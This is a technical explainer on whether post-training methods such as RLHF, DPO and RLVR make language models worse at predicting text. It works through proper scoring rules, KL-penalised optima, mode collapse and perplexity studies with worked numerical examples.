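# Text prediction and goal pursuit in fine-tuned language models

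## What do predicting text and pursuing a goal mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. To generate text, software picks a fragment, appends it and runs the model again. Developers usually train a language model in two phases. During pretraining, they train it only to predict the next fragment, using trillions of fragments of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it is meant to make the model useful for answering questions, following instructions, writing working programs or operating other software.

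Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference between predicting text and pursuing a goal with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model that Meta released in 2024, gives George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops. The first output is a reasonable guess at how a web page might continue, but a poor answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave this mismatch as their reason for building InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants. It is less clear what happens to a model's ability to predict text when developers train it for something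 else, and whether being good at prediction makes a model better or worse at pursuing goals.

### Predicting the next token

The fragments, called tokens, are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. At each position in a training document, the model gives a probability p to the token that appears there, and the training program records a loss of −log p (with natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the average loss. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the document.

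The logarithm matters because it makes the true probabilities the best ones to give. A rule for scoring forecasts is proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution Q can't improve their expected score by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if any other report lowers it. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a strictly proper rule as one where S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every report P, with equality only when P = Q. Here S(P, Q) is the expected score for reporting P when outcomes follow Q.

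Suppose that 70% of documents continue a certain phrase with "rain" and 30% with "snow". A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected log loss of 0.61. Sharpening the forecast to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the loss to 0.76, and flattening it to even odds raises it to 0.69. A different rule rewards the model with the probability it placed on the token that occurs. If the model places p on "rain", its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. This rule is improper because the best report under it is certainty of rain, not the true frequencies, and a model trained on it would learn to give "snow" a probability of 0.

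Other strictly proper rules exist, such as the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain that language modelling settled on the logarithm for a practical reason. The Brier score of a text depends on the probabilities of all possible texts, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows V to the power T texts of length T. The logarithmic score is the only proper rule that depends only on the probability of the text that occurred. Shao and colleagues also show that other rules can be used by applying them one token at a time. A model that matches every next-token distribution also matches the distribution of whole texts.

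This guarantee holds only at an optimum that no finite model reaches, and it concerns the training text rather than the facts. If most training pages that open in a certain way go on to repeat a myth, predicting the myth gives the lowest loss.

Text prediction is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. Giving a very low probability to even one token that appears in the text can raise perplexity sharply. If the last token had received 1/2048 instead of 1/8, the perplexity would be 16, even though the other three predictions are unchanged.

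### The stages of post-training

Post-training commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to predict the answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote demonstrations for a set of about 13,000 prompts. Recent sets are far larger and mostly machine-written. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The loss is the same −log p as in pretraining, but developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model is trained to predict only the answers. They also update the weights in smaller steps. An SFT model is therefore still a text predictor, and the argument about proper scoring still holds.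 Only the target distribution has changed, from a wide range of documents to a particular kind of answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) drops the example answer. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a person, or nowadays often another model, marks the better one. From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a number. The difference between two numbers stands for the odds: a lead of one point means a 73% chance that the judge prefers that answer. (The formula is 1/(1 + e^−d) for a lead of d.) The language model then answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, writes the objective as

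average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model).

The subtracted part is the KL penalty. It is the average, over answers the tuned model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model. An answer that has become four times as likely contributes log 4, or about 1.39. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. The penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on the starting model's predictions. The reward does not depend on how often anyone would write such an answer.

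Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but without a reward model or sampling. Its loss is −log σ(β × [g(better) − g(worse)]), where σ is the formula above and g is the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. DPO looks closer to text prediction than RLHF does, since it works on fixed texts and their log probabilities. But its loss depends only on the gap between the two g values, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. A loss for predicting the preferred answer would rise in that case.

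In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code. The data are prompts whose answers can be checked, and the objective is a high average score. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with those of the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a successful attempt then gets a weight of +1.73, and every token in a failed one gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the weights are zero and the problem's rewards contribute nothing to training.

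Wolfe points out in *Agentic World Models* that a loss of this kind is nearly identical to the supervised one. If its weights are all set to the same positive number, it becomes the next-token prediction loss. RLVR therefore changes the training text and these weights more than the form of the loss. The model trains on its own writing, and the score determines whether a token becomes more or less likely.

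Real pipelines don't always follow this sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few that are fully open. The base model was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens. The reasoning and chat versions then went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, while the RL-Zero variant went straight from the base model to RLVR. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), had reinforcement learning before DPO. By 2026, several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, were training separate specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then combining their skills in one student model, which learns from the specialists on text it generates itself.

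A recent base model is trained only with the prediction loss, but some of the text it learns to predict already looks like an assistant's work. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into a 100-billion-token training stage before post-training. This complicates every comparison of a model before and after post-training.

### Agents and goals

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that takes a task and the history so far and returns a probability for each possible action. An agent is a system that acts according to a policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the agent's objective as maximizing the expected sum of rewards across environments and tasks. For a chat model, the action is the answer, and the episode ends with a single score. A model that uses tools may also take actions such as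 sending a search query or running a terminal command. The result is added to the history, and the score may come only after dozens of steps.

Goal-directed behaviour, in this sense, means choosing outputs for their effect on a score, and it doesn't imply inner wishes. A chess program that picks moves by their effect on its winning chances fits the definition, and so does a language model after RLVR. A base model can produce the same move by predicting how a transcript continues. An accurate predictor continues a grandmaster's game with a strong move, because transcripts of such games contain strong moves, but it continues a beginner's game with a blunder. A model rewarded for winning during training should play the strong move in both games.

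### Two meanings of "world model"

Some researchers hold that base models have a world model and that post-training damages it. Others are adding world models to agents to improve how they act. The two groups are often talking about different things, so their views don't necessarily conflict.

A *text world model* gives accurate probabilities for how an arbitrary document continues. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) use "world model" in this sense in *Predicting vs. Acting*, with perplexity as the test. An *environment model* predicts what an agent will observe after a given action, such as the page that loads after a click or the error message after a command. The Qwen team's language world model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is an environment model because it generates the next observation from the interaction history and the latest action. Papers don't use these labels consistently. In *Bridging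 the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "text world model" for an environment model whose predictions take the form of text.

The two abilities do overlap. A log of an agent at work is itself a document, in which actions and observations alternate. Zhu splits the probability of the next action and observation into two factors:

p(action, observation | history, task) = p(action | history, task) × p(observation | history, action, task).

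The first factor is a policy and the second is an environment model, and a model learns both at once from next-token training on such logs. Ordinary text is less useful for this because it mostly records what people did and what happened as a result, whereas an agent needs to predict what *would* happen if it did something that perhaps nobody wrote about. Zhu warns that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. Standard reinforcement learning does not directly solve this problem either because, as Wolfe explains, developers usually exclude the environment's responses from the loss and train only on the tokens that the agent wrote.

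### Measuring confidence and success

Perplexity covers every token of a text. For questions with right and wrong answers, researchers also measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. They take the confidence either from the probability the model assigns to its answer or from a figure it writes out, and the two can differ. If a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence and six are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

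Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers with different levels of confidence. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, measure the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose that, besides those ten answers, a model gives thirty more at 95% confidence and gets 27 of them right. The gap in the new bin is 5 points, and the ECE is (10 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.05)/40, or about 0.09.

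A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 60% of questions right and attaches "60%" to every answer has an ECE of zero. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about a weather forecast that only repeats the historical average. It is calibrated but lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the forecast on few outcomes. Proper scoring rules account for both calibration and sharpness. For a single answer, the Brier score can be taken as the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The ten answers above score 0.28 on average at 80% confidence and would have scored 0.24 at 60%. Confidence that separated the six right answers from the four wrong ones would lower the score further.

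Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model that always solves the same 50 out of 100 tasks and never solves the others has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A second model, with an independent 30% chance of solving every task on each try, has a pass@1 of 30% but a pass@10 of 97%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Which model is more capable depends on whether the user gets one attempt or many.

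### Three separate questions

Whether prediction and goal pursuit conflict depends on three separate questions. The first is mathematical and asks whether the distribution that earns the most reward differs from the one that best predicts text. The second is empirical and asks whether the models developers actually train lose predictive ability, and which kinds they lose. The third is whether skill at prediction makes a system better at acting. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, the two distributions could be far apart while real training does little harm to prediction, because it stops early and keeps the model near its starting point. A model could also get worse at continuing web pages while getting better at predicting what a terminal will return.

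## Why might the two kinds of training conflict?

Prediction training and reward training score the same probabilities by different rules. For a single prompt, simple algebra shows which probabilities score best under each rule and how far apart they are. Extending this to a whole model takes a further argument, because a model receives millions of different prompts and could in principle handle them differently.

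### The best distribution under each objective

Suppose that a model has read the question "Is a tomato a fruit?" and that only three one-word replies can follow. On the web pages that contain the question, the reply is "Yes" 50% of the time, "Maybe" 30% of the time and "No" 20% of the time. Write p(y) for these shares and q(y) for the model's probabilities. The average log loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y), where Σ stands for a sum over the replies. Because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, this loss is lowest when q matches p. Splitting it into two parts shows what a mismatch costs:

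average loss = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The sum before the plus sign is the entropy of the text. It doesn't depend on the model, and here it is 1.03, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.8. The sum after the plus sign is a KL divergence, the extra loss from the mismatch.

The average reward is Σ q(y) r(y), which does not depend on p. Moving one percentage point of probability from one reply to another changes the average by 0.01 times the difference between their rewards. If "Yes" earns 1 and the other replies earn 0, moving probability to "Yes" always raises the average, so the model with the highest average reward always replies "Yes". That model gives "No" a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite if "No" is the reply on even one page.

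Moving probability between two outputs with the same reward doesn't change the expected reward. Any distribution confined to the top-scoring outputs is therefore optimal, whether it spreads its probability widely or puts it all on one output. The text's own distribution is optimal only if every continuation that occurs in the text earns the top reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this problem doesn't come from a badly designed reward. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, few people would want a model that only ever writes the single best text.

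Maximizing reward doesn't require a model to settle on one output when several are correct, though some accounts hold that it does. Asked for a number whose square is 9, a model that says 3 half of the time and −3 the other half earns an average reward of 1, the same as a model that always says 3. This contradicts Proposition 4.1 of *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, in which Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state that, without a term that rewards randomness, any optimal solution puts all its probability on one correct output. Their proof relies on a theorem about linear objectives, which guarantees only that at least one optimum lies at a corner of the set of distributions, where one output has probability 1. In the appendix, they acknowledge that any distribution on correct outputs reaches the same maximum, and they limit their conclusion to optima at corners.

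*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a more accurate description by separating the total probability of correct outputs from how that probability is divided among them. RLVR raises the total but does not constrain how it is divided.

### Why variety can disappear anyway

An objective that permits variety doesn't protect it, and the training process itself can favour one correct answer over another. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that has one adjustable number per output and follows the exact gradient of average reward. For two outputs i and j, they derive

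rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j,

where p is now the learner's current probability for an output and a is the output's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Since each advantage is multiplied by a probability, an output that is already common gets a larger push than an equally good rare one.

Suppose the learner starts by answering 3 with probability 0.4, −3 with probability 0.2 and 81, which is wrong, with probability 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The logarithm of their ratio then grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. According to the equation, the ratio rises from 2 to 1 at the start to about 3 to 1 when wrong answers have fallen to 10%, and about 8 to 1 when they have fallen to 1%. At that point the learner answers 3 about 88% of the time and −3 about 11% of the time, although both answers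 earn the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues describe the growth of the ratio as exponential and the collapse as inevitable. "Exponential" is too strong for equally good answers. Their advantage shrinks towards zero as wrong answers disappear, so the ratio keeps rising but more and more slowly. Collapse may not be inevitable in practice either, because real training runs stop and a neural network can't adjust one output without affecting others. The analysis does establish a direction of drift, towards less diverse outputs. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), which tested models on finding paths through graphs, also reports that the diversity of outputs kept falling during training without a KL penalty.

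The drift can even make the highest-reward response less likely for a while. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a prompt with one best response, an inferior response that starts out twice as likely, and many worthless ones. As training moves probability away from the worthless responses, the inferior response becomes more likely relative to the best one. To reach a near-optimal policy, the learner must pass through a stage where its coverage of the best response is exponentially worse than at the start. Average reward rises throughout this stage, so a developer watching only the reward curve would not notice the problem.

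Methods that restore variety to a model's outputs don't necessarily restore its ability to predict text. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often the output currently occurs. This has a stable solution in which probabilities are proportional to rewards, so a model asked for a number whose square is 9 would give the two correct answers, 3 and −3, equally often. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* likewise argues for an even spread over all correct answers. In ordinary text, though, people presumably answer 3 far more often than −3, and a good predictor has to reproduce that imbalance.

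### What the KL penalty changes

The KL penalty brings the starting model back into the objective. With p0 for the starting model's distribution, training now seeks the q that maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p0(y)],

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one output to another can't help, so the marginal value of probability must be the same for every output. Differentiating with respect to q(y) gives that value, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps:

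r(y) − β (log [q(y)/p0(y)] + 1) = constant.

Solving for q(y) gives log q(y) = log p0(y) + r(y)/β + another constant, and therefore

q*(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is the starting distribution with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. There is only one such optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows this by rewriting the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between q and q*, and that divergence is zero only when the two are equal.

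In the tomato example, a starting model that predicts the web pages perfectly has p0 values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If β is 0.5, the factor for "Yes" is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and the factor for each other reply is 1. Multiplying p0 by these factors gives 3.69, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum, 4.19, gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. On the original pages, the average log loss rises from 1.03 to 1.46 and perplexity from 2.8 to 4.3. Other values of β give the following optima.

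| β | "Yes" | "Maybe" | "No" | KL divergence charged by the penalty | Perplexity on the original pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.69 | 208 |

The added loss equals log Z minus the starting model's average reward divided by β, which here is 1.43 − 1, or 0.43. It is zero if every possible output earns the same reward and positive otherwise. So if the starting model predicts perfectly, any reward that differs between outputs makes the optimum a worse predictor, whatever β is.

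Real starting models are imperfect, so tuning on a reward can improve their predictions. If the true shares had been 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the same tuning would have lowered perplexity from 2.3 to 2.0, because the starting model had given "Yes" too low a probability. This improvement would be luck, since the reward contains no information about the true shares. The reward can improve prediction only when people write what it favours more often than the starting model predicts.

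The last two columns of the table also show that the penalty is a poor measure of lost predictive ability. However small β becomes, the divergence used in the penalty stays below 0.69, the logarithm of 2, because the probability of "Yes" can at most double, but perplexity can grow without limit. This is because the penalty averages over the tuned model's own answers, which are nearly all "Yes", while perplexity averages over the original pages, half of which say something else. A tuned model can therefore stop giving an answer that people often write and incur only a small penalty.

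The formula keeps the starting model's odds between outputs that earn the same reward. "Maybe" remains one and a half times as likely as "No" in every row, and a model tuned this way on the square-of-9 question would keep its 2-to-1 ratio between 3 and −3. How much variety this preserves depends on the starting model. If the starting model writes one correct solution a hundred times as often as another, the optimum will too. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, with a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated, so an algorithm that matched it exactly would still produce little variety.

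Staying near the starting model can also limit reward. With β at 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the odds of one output against another can grow by at most a factor of 7.4, so a correct answer that starts at one in a million stays extremely rare. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* finds this trade-off in its analysis, where the penalty preserves diversity and helps generalisation when the base model is already capable, but holds back learning when the base model is weak.

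### Reward as evidence

The formula for q* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues treat it as a case of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and the tuned model as the posterior. The likelihoods are valid probabilities only if no reward exceeds zero, which they assume. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the tomato example meets this condition and leaves the optimum unchanged. The rewards become 0, −1 and −1, and the likelihoods become 1, 0.135 and 0.135. Multiplying the likelihoods by the prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, as before.

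The evidence is the assumption that the text meets the standard the reward expresses. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the posterior is the distribution of the starting model's texts given that they are inoffensive. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight, and halving β has the same effect as updating on the evidence twice. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for whole trajectories of an agent, so it isn't limited to single answers.

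Korbak and colleagues conclude more broadly from this that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. Maximising reward without the penalty produces degenerate text. Generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of reward maximisation with the penalty. They infer that RLHF succeeds because of its target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They also separate the choice of target from the method of reaching it. Rejection sampling, for instance, leaves the base model unchanged and discards its outputs until one is acceptable.

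On the opposing view, reward training turns a model of text into an optimiser that gives up accurate conditional prediction to get high scores. Suppose cheerful text earns a high reward and the prompt opens a story set at a funeral. A mild Bayesian update would favour cheerful developments that such stories sometimes contain, such as a fond anecdote about the dead. An optimiser under a weak penalty might move the characters to a wedding in the next sentence because that scores higher, even though almost no author would write it.

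Both descriptions fit the same formula, and the penalty weight β largely determines which is more informative. When β is large, the tuned model stays close to the prior and behaves much like a predictor that has learned something about the text. As β approaches zero, differences in reward far outweigh differences in plausibility. If developers omit the penalty, the objective contains no prior, and the equivalence no longer applies.

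The Bayesian reading also assumes that training reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is sympathetic to this reading, warns that in practice an explicit KL penalty often made little difference compared with stopping training early at a given distance from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues note that the given kind of network may be unable to represent the posterior, and that their theory did not explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a regularity that researchers at Anthropic had found. Their account also takes the reward model as given, but a reward model can give high scores to bad text, and conditioning on a high score then includes conditioning on that error.

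Even a perfect Bayesian update makes a model worse at predicting web pages. The posterior predicts how a text continues given that the text meets the standard. Web pages aren't guaranteed to meet it, so the prior predicts them better. The perplexity of 4.3 in the example is for a perfect update.

### The argument from long answers

The form of the objectives is one source of conflict. Li and colleagues, whose experiments found higher perplexity after RLHF, offer another reason why a model that acts well would have to predict text badly. They start by observing that a prompt almost never determines everything about the document that follows. A base model therefore spreads its probability over many possible documents, and the sampling software draws each token from that spread. Occasionally the software draws a token that doesn't fit, and the model tends to continue from the mistake because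 it relies heavily on the most recent text.

These risks accumulate over a long answer. If each of n tokens has an independent error probability e, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, that is about 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Li and colleagues print a different formula, 1 − P(error)^ℓ for a text of ℓ tokens, which can't be right because it gives 99.9% for a single token with an error probability of 0.1%. They expect the true rate to be higher than independence implies, since one error makes others likelier, though a model that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better than these figures suggest.

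They also consider planning. In reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the reward of the best available action plus the average value of the situations that action may lead to. If what happens next doesn't depend on the action, planning is pointless. If the agent can choose its next situation freely, it does at least as well as it would if that situation were chosen at random, whatever the probabilities. A language model writing a long answer is unusual because much of its future consists of its own later tokens.

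For example, an answer could open with a safe generality that always earns a reward of 0.7, or with the announcement of a numbered argument, which earns 1 if the rest of the answer delivers the argument and 0 if it doesn't. If the model follows through 60% of the time, the announcement earns only 0.6 on average and the generality is the better choice. At 95%, the announcement earns 0.95 and is better. A model that makes its own later text predictable can therefore use plans that would otherwise fail. Li and colleagues propose that this is why RLHF models reuse the same phrases across different answers to a prompt. They call these phrases anchor spans and suggest that the spans work as an outline, giving the model fixed points it can reliably reach.

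If a news story could continue in twenty ways, a good text predictor gives some probability to all twenty. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent has to minimise long-term uncertainty while a text predictor has to maintain it, and that some trade-off is unavoidable "under fixed capacity".

The planning argument adds less than it seems to. When a model writes text, the chosen token is appended, so the environment adds no randomness, and the only uncertainty comes from sampling the model's own distribution. The claim that a writer who can choose each token does at least as well as one who draws tokens at random restates the earlier result about average reward. The argument does add an account of how the narrowing might help, which is plausible for long answers, where a single bad token can spoil much of the text.

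A model that predicts text well can still produce predictable output. Nucleus sampling, which Li and colleagues used in their experiments, discards the least likely tokens before each draw. At a setting of 0.9, it keeps only the smallest group of tokens that covers 90% of the probability. This lowers the risk of a stray token without changing the model's predictions. It can't supply an outline for a long answer, but it shows that the distribution a system samples from can differ from the one it predicts.

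### From one prompt to a whole model

The argument above applies to one prompt at a time. After "Is a tomato a fruit?", a model can't give both the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and the probabilities 0.88, 0.07, 0.05. But it can give one set when the question appears in a forum thread and the other when a user asks it in a chat window, so the optima conflict only where the model can't tell the two situations apart.

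The Alignment Forum post *take 13 rlhf bad conditioning good* describes a way to train such a model without any reward objective. People rate a collection of texts, the developer puts each rating in front of its text, and the model learns to predict the next token of the combined text. To get good text, a user starts the prompt with a high rating. Suppose raters mark every "Yes" page as good, along with 13.5% of the pages that say "Maybe" or "No". The shares of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" among good pages are then 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, the same as the KL-penalised optimum. The shares among the remaining pages are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Good pages make up 57% of the total, so the weighted average of the two sets is the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

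A model that learned these pages perfectly, including some left unrated, would represent both distributions without any loss in predictive accuracy. The method is limited as an alternative to reward training because it learns from existing text. If a prompt asks for a higher rating than any text received, the model has no examples of such text to learn from. The post recommends conditioning over RLHF only for current language models, and says both have problems for agents acting in the real world.

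The last possible source of conflict is limited capacity. Li and colleagues assert that a model of fixed size must trade one ability against the other, but they don't prove it. A proof would have to show that a network of a given size can't reach as low a prediction loss when it must also earn a certain reward in other contexts. Some increase in loss is likely, since a network has a limited number of weights, but the size of the increase is unknown and may be small. The KL-penalised optimum is the starting distribution multiplied by a factor for reward, so a model that produces this distribution can reuse nearly everything a predictor has learned, but it also needs a way to distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

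The training procedure creates a separate risk. Reward training changes weights that the model also uses for every other kind of text, but developers compute the reward and the KL penalty only on answers to the training prompts. A change that keeps the penalty on those answers low could alter the model's forecasts for news articles or forum threads considerably, or hardly at all, and the objective would be the same in either case.

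## Does training on rewards make a model worse at predicting text?

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared how well base models and their tuned versions predict the same documents. The base models came from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo. The tuned versions were Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 (another assistant built on Llama 2) and an RLHF version of OLMo. The tuned models consistently predicted text worse than their base models. These models are now old, and post-training recipes have changed a good deal since. But newer research mostly measures the variety of a model's outputs, so this study is still the broadest test of perplexity.

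### Perplexity on nine collections of text

Li and colleagues tested models on nine collections of text in four groups. The first group represents ordinary pretraining text and consists of Wikipedia, a web crawl called C4 and a set of scientific papers. The second consists of BBC news stories and scientific papers that were released after the models, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. The third is Humpback, a set of instructions with answers. The fourth consists of three sets of conversations with assistants, which are OASST1 and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless sets.

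The tuned models had higher perplexity on both old and new text. This is unsurprising for web pages and scientific papers. Li and colleagues thought it more informative that the tuned models also did worse on instructions and chat, which most resemble their tuning data.

The chat result is weaker evidence of damage than it looks. Preference data include rejected answers, which reward training is meant to make less likely. The conversations also include the user's messages, which SFT normally leaves out of the loss. Many people and models wrote the assistant's replies, so a tuned model with a single style of its own could be very good at chatting and still give those replies a low probability. These explanations don't apply to news stories, so the higher perplexity there is better evidence that the model lost some of its ability to predict text.

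*BehaviorBox* (2025), a study of where one language model predicts better than another, reports perplexity for models from the same two families. Perplexity was more than 4 points higher for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat than for its base model, and nearly 3 points higher for a DPO version of OLMo 7B. How much 4 points matters depends on the starting level. If a model gives a token probability p, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. A rise in perplexity from 6 to 10 adds 0.74 bits per token, but a rise from 16 to 20 adds only 0.32. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) uses this link between prediction and compression to compare the efficiency of 56 open models.

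Post-trained models also predict some kinds of text better, which the average doesn't show. The *BehaviorBox* method looks for groups of words in context that one model predicts better than another. It found 26 such groups when comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version, and the chat version predicted better in 17 of them. The chat version was better at many features of narrative style, web markup and certain grammatical constructions, while the base model was better at source credits, metadata and archival formatting. In both model families tested, the post-trained model was better at conversational phrases.

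Average perplexity can get worse even when most groups improve, because very low probabilities on a minority of tokens can outweigh small gains on the rest. Suppose that the 26 groups are equally common and that the base model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5. The tuned model raises this to 0.6 in 17 groups but lowers it to 0.05 in the other nine. Perplexity then rises from 2.0 to 3.9.

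### Is the ability lost or only hidden?

A tuned model with higher perplexity may still have the information it needs to predict text in its weights, even if that information doesn't reach the output. Li and colleagues tried to recover it by training both the base and tuned models further on each collection, with the ordinary next-token loss. Afterwards, the tuned models still predicted text worse than the base models, even on instructions and chat.

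They conclude only that recovering the ability isn't trivial, which is all the experiment supports. Both kinds of model had the same extra training, and the base models started ahead. A gap that remains after limited training could mean that the tuned models had permanently lost some of the ability, or that they needed more training to catch up. Training each model until its perplexity stopped falling would distinguish between these explanations.

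A newer result shows that extra fine-tuning can improve text prediction in recent models. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports perplexity before and after fine-tuning for 12 checkpoints from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families. The test used seven parts of PALOMA, a benchmark that covers web pages, Wikipedia, newspaper text and other sources. Each checkpoint had two fine-tuned variants, and for 11 of the 12, at least one variant matched or beat the starting checkpoint. Counting the better of two variants makes the result look more favorable. The comparison is also only with the starting checkpoint, which for GPT-OSS had already been post-trained, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement restored what post-training had removed.

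Li and colleagues also checked whether the tuned models had merely become overconfident. If post-training raised every probability to the same power and rescaled the results, the most likely tokens would become more likely and the rest less so, but their ranking would stay the same. A user could then reverse this by flattening the distribution. The Shannon Game tests for this because it uses only the ranking. The score is the number of wrong tokens that a model ranks above the right one. Li and colleagues used it on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages in which the model must predict the last word.

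| Llama 2 model | Exact match | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| 7B, after RLHF | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
| 70B, after RLHF | 66.5% | 8.64 |

Both tuned models needed more guesses, so their rankings of possible words had changed and overconfidence alone can't explain the higher perplexity. The two sizes seem to have changed in different ways. If an exact match means that the first guess was right, we can use the table to calculate the average number of wrong guesses on the remaining passages. For the 7B model, this number barely changed, from 24 before tuning to 23 after, so the model got worse because it made fewer correct first guesses. The 70B model kept nearly all its correct first guesses, but when it missed, it made an average of 26 wrong guesses instead of 19. This is one test on one kind of text, and the results are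 somewhat noisy, since the 7B base model scores a little higher on exact match than the 70B base model.

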